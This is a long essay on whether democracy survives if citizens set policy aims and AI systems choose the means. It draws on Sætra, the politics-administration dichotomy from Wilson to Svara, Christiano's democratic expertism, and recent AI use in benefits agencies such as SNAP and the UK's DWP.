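# Citizens choosing aims while AI chooses means as a democratic division of labor

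## The proposal that citizens set aims and AI chooses means

One proposal for keeping government democratic as artificial intelligence takes over more of its work is a division of labor in which citizens decide what public policy should achieve, mostly through elections and legislatures, and AI systems decide how to achieve it. An aim is a result or value that citizens want policy to secure, including how they want it traded off against other values. A means is a rule, program, procedure or action for pursuing an aim. AI administration means carrying out public policy with automated systems, from fixed rules in code to learned models and language-model agents.

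The idea predates AI. Woodrow Wilson, then a political scientist, separated politics from administration in 1887, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano has more recently defended a democracy in which citizens choose aims and experts work out the means. The closest published version with AI in the experts' place is *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020). Sætra imagines a society that has discovered a "magical decision box", which accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. The box outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra argues that the society should use it, provided that people keep control over society's direction and fundamental aims and have ways to check the system and to manage without it.

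### A benefits agency under the proposal

Suppose a legislature instructs a benefits agency to reduce wrong payments without burdening honest claimants. The agency has millions of claims and can look closely at only some of them. Somebody has to decide which claims to check, and whether to match records in the background, send a letter asking for bank statements, or require an interview and stop payments in the meantime. Under the proposal, the legislature's instruction is the aim, and an AI system makes these decisions.

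Most systems cannot act on the instruction directly, so designers have to turn it into an *objective function*, a formula whose value the system tries to maximize or minimize. For the agency, this might be the money saved by catching wrong payments, minus a set amount for each honest claimant burdened by a check. That amount is a *weight*, a number in the objective function that sets how much one consideration counts against another. A *constraint* is a limit the system may not cross, however much doing so would improve the objective, such as a ban on using nationality. If the system works by predicting which claims are wrong, it also needs a *threshold*, the score at which a prediction triggers an action, in this case a check. Because nobody can observe "burden" directly, the designers will use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. They could use the number of honest claimants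 checked, though this would count a five-minute phone call the same as a month without income.

In an invented example, a system with a low threshold checks 10,000 claims and finds 2,000 wrong ones, at an average of $1,000 each. The other 8,000 checks fall on honest claimants. With a higher threshold, it checks 4,000 claims, of which 1,400 are wrong and 2,600 are honest. If the weight is $50 per honest claimant checked, the low threshold scores $1.6 million and the high one $1.27 million, so the system chooses the low threshold. At $150, the scores are $800,000 and $1.01 million, so it chooses the high one. The choice switches at a weight of about $111, even though the facts about the claimants stay the same.

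### The argument and what it needs

Set out in full, the case for the division of labor has four premises:

1. Citizens are entitled to set the aims of policy.
2. Given the aims, choosing means is a factual question.
3. AI answers such questions at least as well as officials do.
4. Handing over factual questions takes no political authority from citizens.

If all four premises hold, a legislature can let AI choose the means without losing anything, because the choices are at least as good as those officials would have made and citizens keep everything the first premise entitles them to. Sætra's own argument is slightly different. Sætra argues that politics must first find a society's fundamental values, that government should enact whatever policies serve those values best, and that in certain areas AI is better than people at finding and enacting such policies. This argument treats democratic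 authority as an objection to answer, whereas the four-premise version includes it in the argument itself.

Few supporters of democracy will dispute premise 1 as a claim about what citizens are entitled to. But the entitlement must rest on their standing as citizens, however well or badly they judge what they want. Otherwise, a system that predicted their wishes well enough could set the aims too. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), a paper on who should direct research, explains why with an analogy. Even if an AI could predict an election result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the outcome gets its authority from citizens' deliberating and voting. The premise also requires that citizens, or a legislature on their behalf, have fully settled an aim, including its trade-offs. For example, "Reduce wrong payments without burdening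 honest claimants" names two values but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

The argument depends most on premise 2, which follows a respected model from rational choice theory. Let V(o) be the value that citizens' aims give to an outcome o, and P(o | m) the probability that means m leads to that outcome. The best means is the m with the largest sum of P(o | m) × V(o) over all possible outcomes. Citizens supply V, and the only other input is P, which is a matter of evidence. This works only if V ranks every outcome the available means could produce, including those the legislature never thought about, and if means matter only through their outcomes. If people object to secret searches of bank accounts whatever their results, somebody has to write that objection into V or into a constraint before the system starts.

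The division of labor requires that aims come from outside the AI, and there is some support for this premise. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses a US Medicare program that applies AI to requests for advance approval of treatment. Critics describe the program as a bounty on denying care, but the essay points out that officials could equally use AI to minimize the time it takes to approve necessary services. If so, the aim comes from the officials and not from the AI.

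*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) stresses that society must negotiate a proper objective function before AI can optimize it, and that this negotiation is by definition political. A defender of the proposal can accept this, since the paper is criticizing the hope that AI will supply the aims as well. The point becomes an objection to the proposal only where the negotiation stops early and designers have to fill in what is missing. In the example, someone had to pick $50 or $150 because the legislature's sentence contains neither figure.

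Premise 3 is empirical, and it does not require AI to be flawless, because officials make mistakes too. Testing it requires comparing AI with officials on each task, in the place where the system will work, using a measure of success that captures the aim. Sætra assumed AI's superiority for the sake of argument and wrote that the paper would be "null and void" until it arrived. AI's general ability has grown enormously since 2020, but that does not establish that it would do better than officials in a particular office. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, report that no current evaluation accurately captures what AI agents can do in administrative tasks, and that it is hard to predict where agents will fail. They also cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside companies' models and wrongly advised that employers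 could take a cut of their workers' tips. The reporting on MyCity dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about today's models. The lack of accurate evaluations matters more, because without them neither side can establish on which tasks the premise holds.

Premise 4 is plainly true in small cases. A legislature gives away no authority, for example, when it lets engineers calculate the load on a bridge. For the premise to hold for a whole administration, political authority must consist in setting aims, and citizens must be able to notice when a system departs from those aims and take the task back. The premise also covers only factual questions, so it depends on premise 2. To the extent that choosing means involves value judgments, premise 4 does not justify handing over that choice.

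Sætra defends this division of labor by comparing it with present practice, in which most citizens have no part in making policy. Under a technocracy of AI, citizens could debate the direction of society without making policy, as they do now, and a politics confined to fundamental values might be easier to understand and to join. That is a fair point against anyone who idealizes the present system, but it assumes that nobody else gains the authority citizens lack. Rystrøm and colleagues note that when an agency builds on a commercial general-purpose model, the model's developer, the platform provider and the agency each have only partial control over the output.

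### Four kinds of AI administration

AI systems differ in how much of the choice of means they take over. Rystrøm and colleagues sort the systems governments use into five technical classes by what each allows officials and citizens to do. Four broader classes are enough for the question of aims and means, with optimizers as a separate class.

When fixed rules are written in code, people write every rule and the computer applies it. American states determine eligibility for benefits this way, on platforms such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS. These platforms typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software distorted the policy. Even rules that people can read can have effects their makers didn't expect. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may deny them to women on maternity leave.

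Predictive scores come from models that learn patterns in past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in a Pennsylvania county, rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method simple enough for auditors to see which variables raise a score. Other models are hard even for experts to inspect. In either case, people still have to decide what the model should predict and what happens at each score.

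An optimizer searches among policies themselves. Sætra gives the small example of a system that adjusts traffic lights and speed limits to improve traffic flow while minimizing casualties. A larger example is the AI Economist, a research system that found tax policies that both raised productivity and reduced inequality in a simulation.

Language-model agents take instructions in words and carry out a series of actions, such as looking up records, writing to people and updating files. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, along these lines, with a language model that queries the state's data systems to handle complicated requests. Nobody needs to write an objective function for such an agent. It could receive the legislature's sentence about wrong payments and honest claimants word for word, but it would have to strike the balance itself in each case, and there would be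 no written weight for anyone to inspect.

Mökander and Schroeder (2024) draw a distinction that cuts across these kinds. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, they distinguish automating a policy from optimizing one. Automating means having a machine apply a policy that people have already chosen, as when software calculates a tax return. Optimizing means giving the machine a desired outcome and letting it work out the policy. If the benefits agency orders a check on every claim where reported earnings differ from tax records by more than $200 a month, software that finds those claims is automating the policy. A system told to reduce wrong payments at the least burden might discover that a text message before the reporting deadline works better than any check, and drop most of the checks. Only the second system chooses means in the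 sense the proposal intends.

Mökander and Schroeder test the idea on a tax system that AI continually adjusts to reduce economic inequality. They conclude that such a system is possible, but that it would pursue its one aim even when this harmed competing political values. They also see an advantage in optimization, which forces people to state their aims explicitly and formally and so opens those aims to public scrutiny and debate. Officials make trade-offs between aims too, for example when they quietly go easy on claimants who look honest, but no one has voted on those trade-offs. The advantage holds for optimizers if someone publishes the formula, and is much smaller for AI agents whose aim is given as a sentence.

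### How far practice has gone

The fullest public count of government AI uses comes from the United States, where civilian federal agencies must report theirs. The 2025 inventory, completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or awaiting deployment. More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information.

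These numbers measure the spread of AI better than they measure delegation. The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) agencies need not itemize every use of common commercial software unless it is high-impact. The high-impact list includes a voice bot for a veterans' call center and a tool that summarizes clinical data. The label also depends on whether AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings traced 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, when the test was whether AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, but that lost the label in 2025. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. A score used to select people for a check, with staff making the final decision, could lose the label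 for the same reason.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food aid program, closely resembles the benefits example. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that under President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6 percent will have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of the cost of benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. Nevada has bought software that scores possible errors by risk, so that workers can start with the most likely ones. Michigan uses AI and fixed rules to check cases before approval. In three months its system reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or under $9 a case. The state has not disclosed how often the system wrongly flags a case. Officials in both states stress that the systems assist staff, who still make the decisions.

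The error rate is a proxy that counts overpayments and underpayments but omits eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. The government measures those mistakes separately. A state could therefore improve its rate while an eligible family goes without food aid. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch also worries about incentives to deny benefits in error.

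Britain is moving in a similar direction. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review, and that the department has promised staff will make all decisions. Four weeks before that report, the department stated in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it used no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The answer also repeats a commitment to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt activity by the end of 2030–31, but gives no matching figure for the burden on claimants whose claims are in order.

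## The separation of politics from administration and its postwar critics

The proposal has a precursor in the politics-administration dichotomy, the doctrine that deciding policy and carrying it out are separate activities belonging to different people. American reformers proposed it as a remedy for corruption in public offices. By the 1950s most scholars of public administration had rejected it, mainly because administrators plainly make policy. Some of the doctrine survived their criticism, but not the part that a division of labor between citizens and AI most depends on.

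### Wilson's case for leaving means to officials

For much of the nineteenth century, American parties that won an election gave government jobs to their supporters, who often had no training for the work. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace this "spoils system" with competitive examinations, at first for about a tenth of federal jobs. Four years later, in *The Study of Administration*, Wilson still complained of the "poisonous atmosphere of city government". He argued that examinations were only a start and that government also needed better organization and methods and a technically schooled civil service. Wilson thought Prussia and France were ahead on all of these because absolute rulers had built their administrations before democracy arrived.

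Wilson used the separation to reassure the many Americans who distrusted the idea of learning from monarchies. He wrote that administrative questions are not political questions. Politics sets the tasks of administration, but politicians should not manipulate its offices. A country can therefore borrow a method without the purpose it served elsewhere. In Wilson's example, someone who sees a murderous man sharpening a knife cleverly can copy the sharpening without copying the intention to kill. Anyone who treats an AI optimizer as a tool for whatever aims a legislature gives it relies on the same idea.

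Wilson left officials a great deal to decide. He defined public administration as the detailed and systematic execution of public law, but he denied that the official is a "mere passive instrument". He distinguished general plans from special means, and thought officials should have a will of their own in choosing the means. He compared citizens to a householder who doesn't cook dinner and has to trust the cook with the fires and the ovens. Public opinion should act as an "authoritative critic" of the broad lines of policy, but Wilson thought public criticism was a clumsy nuisance in the daily choice of means.

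Wilson attached conditions to this trust. He believed that discretion was safe only where the public could easily tell who had used it, so he wanted to concentrate power in the heads of departments and their branches, who would keep their posts only by open and honest success. Officials also owed hearty allegiance to the policy of the government they served, and that policy had to come from statesmen who answered directly to public opinion. The household can leave the cook alone because it knows who the cook is and can find another. An agency that shares control of an AI system with a model developer and a platform provider would struggle to show the public who had used discretion.

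Wilson's essay had little influence at first. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, reports that the first scholarly reference to it appeared in 1926 and that comments were scarce until the 1950s. Wilson's view also changed. His lecture notes from the early 1890s describe administration as "indirectly a constant source of public law", which is close to the later critics' position.

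### Goodnow's two functions and Weber's obedient official

Frank Goodnow, the first person to teach administrative law in the United States, made the doctrine more systematic. In *Politics and Administration*, Goodnow (1900) compared the state to a person, who has to form a will before acting on it. Politics expresses the state's will and administration executes it, but no government confines each function to a single body. Executives usually fill in the details of the state's will within general principles laid down by the legislature, and legislatures usually have some control over execution.

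Goodnow worried that a party in charge of the administration could use it to sway elections, or to thwart the popular will after voters had expressed it, and that popular government could disappear this way almost unnoticed. He therefore wanted political control over only part of administration. Overeem explains that this part was the plainly executive work, while inspectors, election officers, statisticians and managers were to work independently. On this argument, keeping politicians away from some of the means protects elections as well as efficiency.

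The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in 1918 and 1919, had the opposite fear and wanted to protect politics from administration. He thought weak political leadership had let bureaucrats take over decisions that belonged to politicians. In Overeem's account, Weber's politician fights for a cause and takes personal responsibility for the result, whereas the official works impartially under a superior who bears the responsibility. An official who disagrees with an order should object and then, if the superior insists, carry it out dutifully. Weber saw honor in this, but thought a politician who behaved the same way would deserve contempt. He still expected officials to decide independently and show initiative on large matters as well as small ones. He also recognized that any question, however technical, can become political.

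### Three claims in one doctrine

The politics-administration dichotomy combines three claims that need to be tested separately. The first is that elected politicians make decisions and officials carry them out. The second is that political questions are about values, or what is worth having, while administrative questions are about facts, or what works. The third is that officials should hold their jobs because they are competent, stay out of party contests, and serve governments of every party equally well.

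Administrative discretion, value judgment and partisanship are distinct, as an ordinary case shows. Suppose a claimant returns a benefits form nine days late after a hospital stay, and the law allows an extension for "good cause". A caseworker has to decide whether the stay counts, because the legislature did not. The answer depends partly on a value judgment about how much leniency illness deserves, but the caseworker can make that judgment without favoring any party.

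The proposal for AI depends on the claim about values and facts, which is close to the proposal's second premise, that choosing means under a given aim is a factual question. It doesn't depend on the claim about deciding and executing, because an AI system that chose means would constantly be making decisions.

### Friedrich and Finer on whom officials answer to

If officials make decisions, somebody has to hold them to account. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer disagreed in 1940 and 1941 about who that should be. Friedrich held that making and executing policy are one continuous process, and that parliaments know too little to direct modern administration in detail. He therefore argued that a responsible official answers to technical knowledge and to popular sentiment. In his view, fellow experts can tell when officials have ignored their field's knowledge, even if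 a minister can't.

Finer called this position "radically different from my own." He thought that officials should not set their own course, and that elected representatives should direct them in as much detail as is technically feasible and be able to punish them. A sense of duty was no substitute, in his view, because officials who answer mainly to their consciences and colleagues may do more than the public asked for, however good their intentions. He also argued that such responsibility contributes to efficiency in the long run.

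Both men accepted that officials have some room to choose. Friedrich granted that there is probably more politics in forming policy and more administration in executing it. Overeem records that Finer mocked this as "a delicious understatement". Finer himself demanded detailed orders only as far as was technically feasible.

Each position is stronger on a different kind of question. If a benefits agency's statisticians overstate how many wrong payments a method finds, other statisticians can catch the error, and Friedrich's check works. But no statistical standard determines how much hardship to honest claimants a dollar of savings justifies. Finer's answer suits that question better because the legislature can settle it with an order, but only if legislators notice it in time.

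### Appleby, Waldo and Long

Critics began attacking the claim about deciding and executing before the war. Luther Gulick, an American scholar of administration, wrote in 1933 that circumstances compel government employees with discretion to determine policy. Paul Appleby developed the point in *Policy and Administration* (1949). As Overeem summarizes Appleby's argument, people at each level of a hierarchy see as policy whatever is decided at their own level or above, and as administration whatever they can leave to a lower level. An outside observer sees both at every level. Controversy also moves questions upward. A clerk may decide the wording of a letter to claimants until a newspaper reports that the letter frightened someone into giving up a benefit, after which a minister may want to approve it. If Appleby is right, nobody can draw up a permanent list of merely administrative tasks.

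Later research found officials heavily involved in both preparing and implementing policy, which refutes the claim that politicians decide and officials only execute as a description of government. Overeem accepts this finding but objects that the dichotomy was always a norm, and that facts about behavior cannot refute a norm. That objection works for norms people could follow if they tried. Officials could not follow a rule against ever deciding anything, because no legislature can foresee every circumstance, such as a late form or a hospital stay. Overeem's stronger point is that Wilson, Goodnow and Weber never proposed such a rule and all gave officials wide discretion.

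Dwight Waldo disputed the claim about values and facts. In *The Administrative State*, Waldo (1948) studied the American public administration movement as a chapter in the history of political thought, and found political commitments in work that its members had presented as science. The main one was efficiency. Waldo argued that a thing can be efficient only for some purpose. For example, a large-bore rifle is more efficient than a bag of meal for killing a bear, but less efficient for keeping one alive.

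An order to be efficient doesn't tell a benefits agency how to check claims. One check may recover the most money per hour of staff time, while another disturbs the fewest honest claimants for each wrong payment it finds. Whoever decides what to count has made a value judgment. If a legislature has already said what counts and how much, comparing the checks can be a factual matter. This is consistent with Waldo's argument, since he allowed that efficiency is a useful standard within a framework of consciously held values.

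In *Power and Administration* (1949), Norton Long argued that a statute and a place in the hierarchy do not give an American agency enough power to do its job. Parties are too loose to give it a clear mandate, and a president cannot protect every agency, so its leaders have to collect support from legislators, interest groups and the people they serve. This need for support directly affects the choice of means. An agency might drop the method it knows would work best because that method would anger a group whose backing it needs at the next budget. Wilson's reformers had hoped to take such calculations out of administration, but Long thought an agency that neglected them might be unable to act at all.

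Long (1952), in *Bureaucracy and Constitutionalism*, also questioned the starting point of Goodnow's scheme. If administration executes the will of the people, somebody has to find out what that will is, and the answer can depend greatly on how they ask. Presidents, both houses of Congress, the Supreme Court and the pollster George Gallup had all claimed to speak for it. Long regarded the will of the people as a symbol that legitimates the acts of any group able to identify itself with it. Having AI choose the means would not reduce this difficulty. The choice might depend less on allies than an agency's does, but the system would still take its aims from whichever body had won the right to state them.

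### Simon's factual and ethical premises

Herbert Simon, later a pioneer of artificial intelligence, agreed that officials make decisions but tried to save the distinction between facts and values. *Administrative Behavior* (1947) applies it to the premises of each decision instead of to institutions. A factual premise is a statement about the world that evidence can in principle show to be true or false. An ethical premise states what ought to be, which evidence alone cannot settle. Simon took the distinction from logical positivism, a school of philosophy that limited knowledge to logic and testable statements.

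An agency might consider writing to every claimant whose reported earnings fall at least $200 below the figure in tax records. If it expects one letter in five to reveal a wrong payment, that expectation is a factual premise. The judgment that finding one wrong payment justifies worrying four honest people is an ethical premise. The agency needs both premises to conclude that it should send the letters.

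Simon thought that a community should validate its ethical premises through democratic institutions, and that experts are better placed to supply the factual ones. In his view, whether a question goes to the legislature or an agency should depend on how large its ethical part is and how much people disagree about it. Officials would still make many value judgments. In these they should respond to the community's values, including values that no statute mentions, and remain fully answerable if the legislature disagrees.

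This scheme differs from a division between aims and means. Simon warned that means are seldom neutral in value, citing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Supporters could describe the ban as a means to temperance, but it raised questions about personal liberty and police methods that soon mattered more than temperance. For Simon, those questions are ethical even though they concern means. So a defender of AI administration who relies on Simon has to ask citizens for goals and for value premises about methods. The philosopher John Dewey and the political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that people can supply such premises in advance, because they often learn what they want by trying out means.

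Waldo and Simon argued about the scheme in the *American Political Science Review* in 1952. Waldo argued that no factual decision is free of values, because to decide is to choose between alternatives and choosing brings in values. Simon replied that political theorists wrote in a loose, literary style and tolerated reasoning that would get a failing grade in an elementary logic course.

Simon was right on the logic, because his book had separated factual premises from ethical ones without claiming that any whole decision was purely factual. But Waldo's objection matters a great deal in practice, because officials have to make whole decisions. If every decision has an ethical premise, a legislature can't delegate a class of decisions on the ground that they are all factual. It must first write down the ethical premises for that class or accept that officials will supply them. The distinction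 between facts and values therefore remains useful for analyzing decisions, at least before considering the argument that scientists make value judgments even in accepting a factual claim. Waldo's objection does refute the belief that the division between agencies and legislatures already separates facts from values, but Simon had largely given up that belief himself.

### Overeem and Svara on what remains

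Neither Appleby nor Simon gave much reason to reject the claim that the civil service should be neutral in party politics, and Appleby himself kept a distinction between administration and partisan politics. Overeem argues that the critics overlooked this claim when they replaced "politics" with "policy". Wilson's fellow reformers had wanted to keep party interests out of government offices. Gulick's 1933 essay recast this as a separation of policy from administration, and within two decades scholars were treating the new version as the traditional one. In *The Value of the Dichotomy*, Overeem (2005) argues that officials' deep involvement in making policy does not show that the dichotomy is false.

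Overeem defends a version in which officials should be separate from partisan politics and subordinate to elected politicians on policy. One reason, borrowed from the political scientist Andrew Dunsire, is that voters need some office-holders whom they can remove often and without violence, and others who stay long enough to build skill. People in the long-term posts must not take sides on questions that divide the public, or voters will want to remove them too.

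Overeem also uses the critics' favorite evidence, administrative discretion, against them. Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, Overeem points out that it exists only inside limits set by some authority. An official with discretion therefore still has a superior and has not become a politician. This is correct about the official's standing but less reassuring about the official's influence, because a legislature can draw the limits so widely that they include the questions voters care about most.

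James Svara prefers to give up the dichotomy and, in *The Myth of the Dichotomy* (2001), describes politics and administration as complementary. He had studied American cities in which an elected council hires a professional manager, and in 1985 he divided the work of council and manager into mission, policy, administration and management. The council largely sets the mission and the manager largely runs the organization, but they share policy and administration. Officials help shape policy, elected members look into how it is working, and each side is supposed to respect what the other does well.

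Svara also rejects attempts to rescue the dichotomy by loosening it. The strict doctrine, as Svara defines it, keeps administrators from shaping policy and presumably from using discretion. Robert Montjoy and Douglas Watson had proposed a version that lets administrators take part in policy but keeps them out of party politics. Svara answers that a one-way dichotomy, with elected officials barred from administration and administrators free to make policy, is "not conceptually possible". Overeem replies that Svara never shows why, and the reply seems right, because a barrier can work in one direction without contradiction. But Svara's objection to the name is reasonable, since many readers will take "dichotomy" to mean that administrators stay out of policy.

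Overeem and Svara disagree more about terms than about how politicians and administrators should work together. Overeem would accept Svara's guidelines for that relationship, provided people recognize that the guidelines rest on the dichotomy as a constitutional principle, which requires governments to keep working to preserve a distance between politics and administration. Some evidence suggests that officials themselves value this distance. Overeem cites Steven Maynard-Moody and Marisa Kelly's analysis of 54 stories that public managers told about dealing with elected officials. Maynard-Moody and Kelly considered the dichotomy intellectually untenable and a poor description of the managers' work, but found that it still guided the managers' behavior.

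Neutral service is thus the one claim that survives the criticism, and it is valuable. A benefits agency that checked the opposition's supporters more often would be corrupt even if its methods were efficient. But neutrality does little to support the AI proposal, because even a scrupulously neutral official would have to choose whether to value the burden on an honest claimant at $50 or $150.

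## Democratic theories that leave means to experts

Thomas Christiano's division of labor between citizens and experts would let citizens choose between $50 and $150. Wilson and Goodnow wanted to repair government offices, but Christiano was concerned with political equality. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he asks how people with jobs and families, and little time to study policy, can still govern as equals. Philip Kitcher proposes a similar division for scientific research, and Robin Hanson proposes one that replaces the experts with betting markets.

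### What citizens choose

Christiano (2019) explains in *Democracy, Participation, and Information* that citizens choose both the values society pursues and the trade-offs between them. The values include procedural ones, such as rights, and results, such as less poverty. Citizens could therefore rule out secret searches of bank accounts even if such searches caught more fraud. Each citizen has equal power in the process, and the choices must be definite enough to guide policy.

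Citizens' choice of aims has limits. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano derives both democracy and basic liberal rights from a principle of public equality, which requires that people be able to see that their society treats them as equals. A majority that voted to silence a minority would violate the principle that gives it authority, so nobody would have a duty to obey that decision on democratic grounds.

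Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, also asks citizens for "trade-off schedules" where aims conflict. A schedule can set more than one weight. In the benefits agency example, citizens might subtract $50 for each of the first 3,000 honest claimants checked and $150 for each one after that, because they tolerate a few needless checks but object to mass suspicion. The lower threshold, with 8,000 honest claimants checked, would then score $1.1 million and the higher one $1.27 million, so the system would choose the higher threshold. A flat weight of $50 favored the lower one.

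Christiano's theory requires elections to settle aims precisely, which they rarely do. In his account, voters mostly choose between packages of aims that parties and civic groups have prepared. Ivanković (2015), in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, objects that a party has reason to add any aim that might attract votes, so people end up voting for many aims they don't hold. The same incentive makes parties vague about trade-offs, since a party that promises both fewer wrong payments and less trouble for honest claimants gains nothing by saying how much of one it would give up for the other.

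Ivanković's main objection concerns framing effects, in which people answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Voters might support tougher checks if told that one claim in ten is wrong, but oppose them if told that nine in ten are right. Ivanković would bring in specialists who know how wording sways people and can help present choices fairly. Somebody has to word the question anyway, but this remedy gives experts influence over the choice of aims, the one choice that Christiano reserves for citizens.

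### Why equality covers aims but not means

Christiano's case for equality begins with the fact that people disagree about justice and the common good, and that their views tend to favor the interests they know best. Suppose a state gave university graduates two votes each because it believed they think more clearly about values. No standard for ranking people's moral judgment is generally accepted, so everyone else would have good reason to think that the state cared less about their interests.

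This argument holds even if some people judge values better than others. A citizen may think a friend or a priest wiser and follow that person's advice, but the state has no publicly acceptable way to appoint the wise. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Christiano co-wrote adds that people come to understand their own values and interests deeply in everyday life, but they can't learn economics or epidemiology that way.

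Christiano thinks that society can recognize expertise about means. He borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, knows the arguments in the field, and can test those arguments and extend them to new problems. Other members of the field can check all of this. A government can therefore trust an epidemiologist's forecast over a plumber's without implying that plumbers matter less.

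The contrast is weaker where experts disagree along political lines, or where their advice already contains a value judgment. It also doesn't show that experts will use their knowledge to benefit others. *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy* (Prijić-Samaržija, 2015) reports a worry found in Kitcher's work that experts have class and professional interests of their own and may be poor judges of the general interest.

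### Four safeguards against unfaithful or mistaken experts

Christiano sees two ways the division of labor can fail. Experts may pursue their own aims, or those of an employer, instead of the citizens' aims, which economists call a principal-agent problem. The people who make decisions may also not know or not use the best available science. Christiano relies on four safeguards, which he calls solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions.

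Solidarity means that citizens and some experts share a background, political aims and a rough idea of how to achieve them. A warehouse worker might trust an economist employed by the warehouse workers' union because the economist wants what the workers want. Solidarity reduces the risk of betrayal, but it does little to ensure that the experts are right, since people who think alike can easily make the same mistake.

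Overlapping understanding lets people pass on knowledge that they only partly share. In Christiano's example, an economist explains a theory to a policy analyst, who also knows the law and the political background. The analyst explains it to politicians and journalists, who explain it to citizens. Each person in the chain knows enough to question the one before, so the analyst can challenge an economist who bluffs.

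Competition between parties can expose both bad evidence and neglected aims, because it gives each party's experts a reason to look for what the others have left out. If the government's advisers predict that a new check on benefit claims will save $100 million, the opposition's advisers might point out that the forecast omits the cost of appeals. They are more likely to notice this if they care more about claimants than the government's advisers do.

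Sanctions penalize failure. Networks of scientists monitor whether policies work, and an adviser whose forecasts keep failing can lose credibility, political support and eventually a job. All four safeguards depend on experts having colleagues, careers and political views, so they may not carry over to AI systems.

### Whether citizens can tell that their aims are being pursued

Christiano at first thought it was enough for the safeguards to work. In his view, society was democratic if citizens chose the aims and experts faithfully pursued them, whether or not citizens knew this was happening. He was reluctant to require that citizens know it because he feared they would then need much of the experts' own knowledge.

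Prijić-Samaržija objects that this amounts to blind trust, because people would have to obey decisions they didn't understand on the basis of a process they had no reason to think reliable. She accepts that everyone, scientists included, must rely on experts in other fields. But she wants experts to have only "derivative" authority, which rests on citizens' own reasons for thinking it wiser to trust the experts than themselves. Those reasons could include an expert's record, an institution's reputation, or evidence that the four safeguards are operating.

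Christiano heard the objection at a summer school in 2014 and accepted it. In the 2015 reply he called his earlier picture of democracy unattractive, and in 2019 he wrote that choosing aims seems to give citizens incomplete control unless they can be reasonably confident that society is pursuing those aims. Citizens are also better able to reconsider an aim when they can see what pursuing it has done to their society.

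His solution, which he credits to Prijić-Samaržija, is that the safeguards can also provide the confidence. If a party relies on science that the relevant field considers seriously deficient, rival experts have an incentive to say so. Citizens can notice when these "alarm bells go off" without understanding the science.

These alarms, like Friedrich's check by fellow experts, detect bad science much better than they detect a wrong weight. If an agency used $50 where citizens would have chosen $150, rival parties and claimants' organizations might protest, but only if they could see the number.

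Citizens also differ in how well they can follow such warnings. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that the division of labor makes equal political power impossible, because lawyers and managers learn about law and policy through their work while dishwashers don't. Christiano takes this argument seriously, partly because studies find that American politicians respond more to the affluent. He suggests strengthening unions and giving workers a say in running firms, so that more people would pick up political knowledge at work. Several recent studies support him, finding less unequal representation in districts with strong unions, although he describes this research as relatively new.

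### Brennan's yacht owner

The philosopher Jason Brennan doubts that citizens could supervise the experts at all. In *Values-Only Voting?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians that includes passages from his book *Against Democracy*, he compares Christiano's citizens to a yacht owner who names a destination and has the captain sail there. An owner who can't sail can still see whether the yacht has reached Bermuda or Haiti, and can fire the captain.

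Voters often can't make even that check. Brennan imagines that they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles over the next four years. The party may have failed, or it may have done the best anyone could in terrible conditions. To tell which, voters would need to know what would have happened under other policies, which requires the social science that Christiano agrees they lack. They could ask experts, but Brennan replies that if voters were good at choosing between expert assessments, they would hardly need Christiano's scheme.

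That reply goes too far, because noticing that most economists reject a party's program is much easier than designing a better one. Christiano points out that people manage their health and their cars reasonably well by relying on doctors and mechanics whose reasoning they can't follow. But he claims only that citizens can be confident that the expert opinion behind policy isn't seriously deficient. That would help voters reject a Full Employment Party with crank economics. They still couldn't tell which of two respectable programs would have created more jobs, so they have less control than the phrase "in the driver's seat" suggests.

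Christiano also points out that groups that gained the vote have generally seen governments do more for them. He cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 greatly improved the economic fortunes of Black southerners and of many poor white ones. This is good evidence that having the vote helps people with little formal knowledge of policy, but weaker evidence for Christiano's division of labor, because those voters were choosing between parties that offered means as well as aims.

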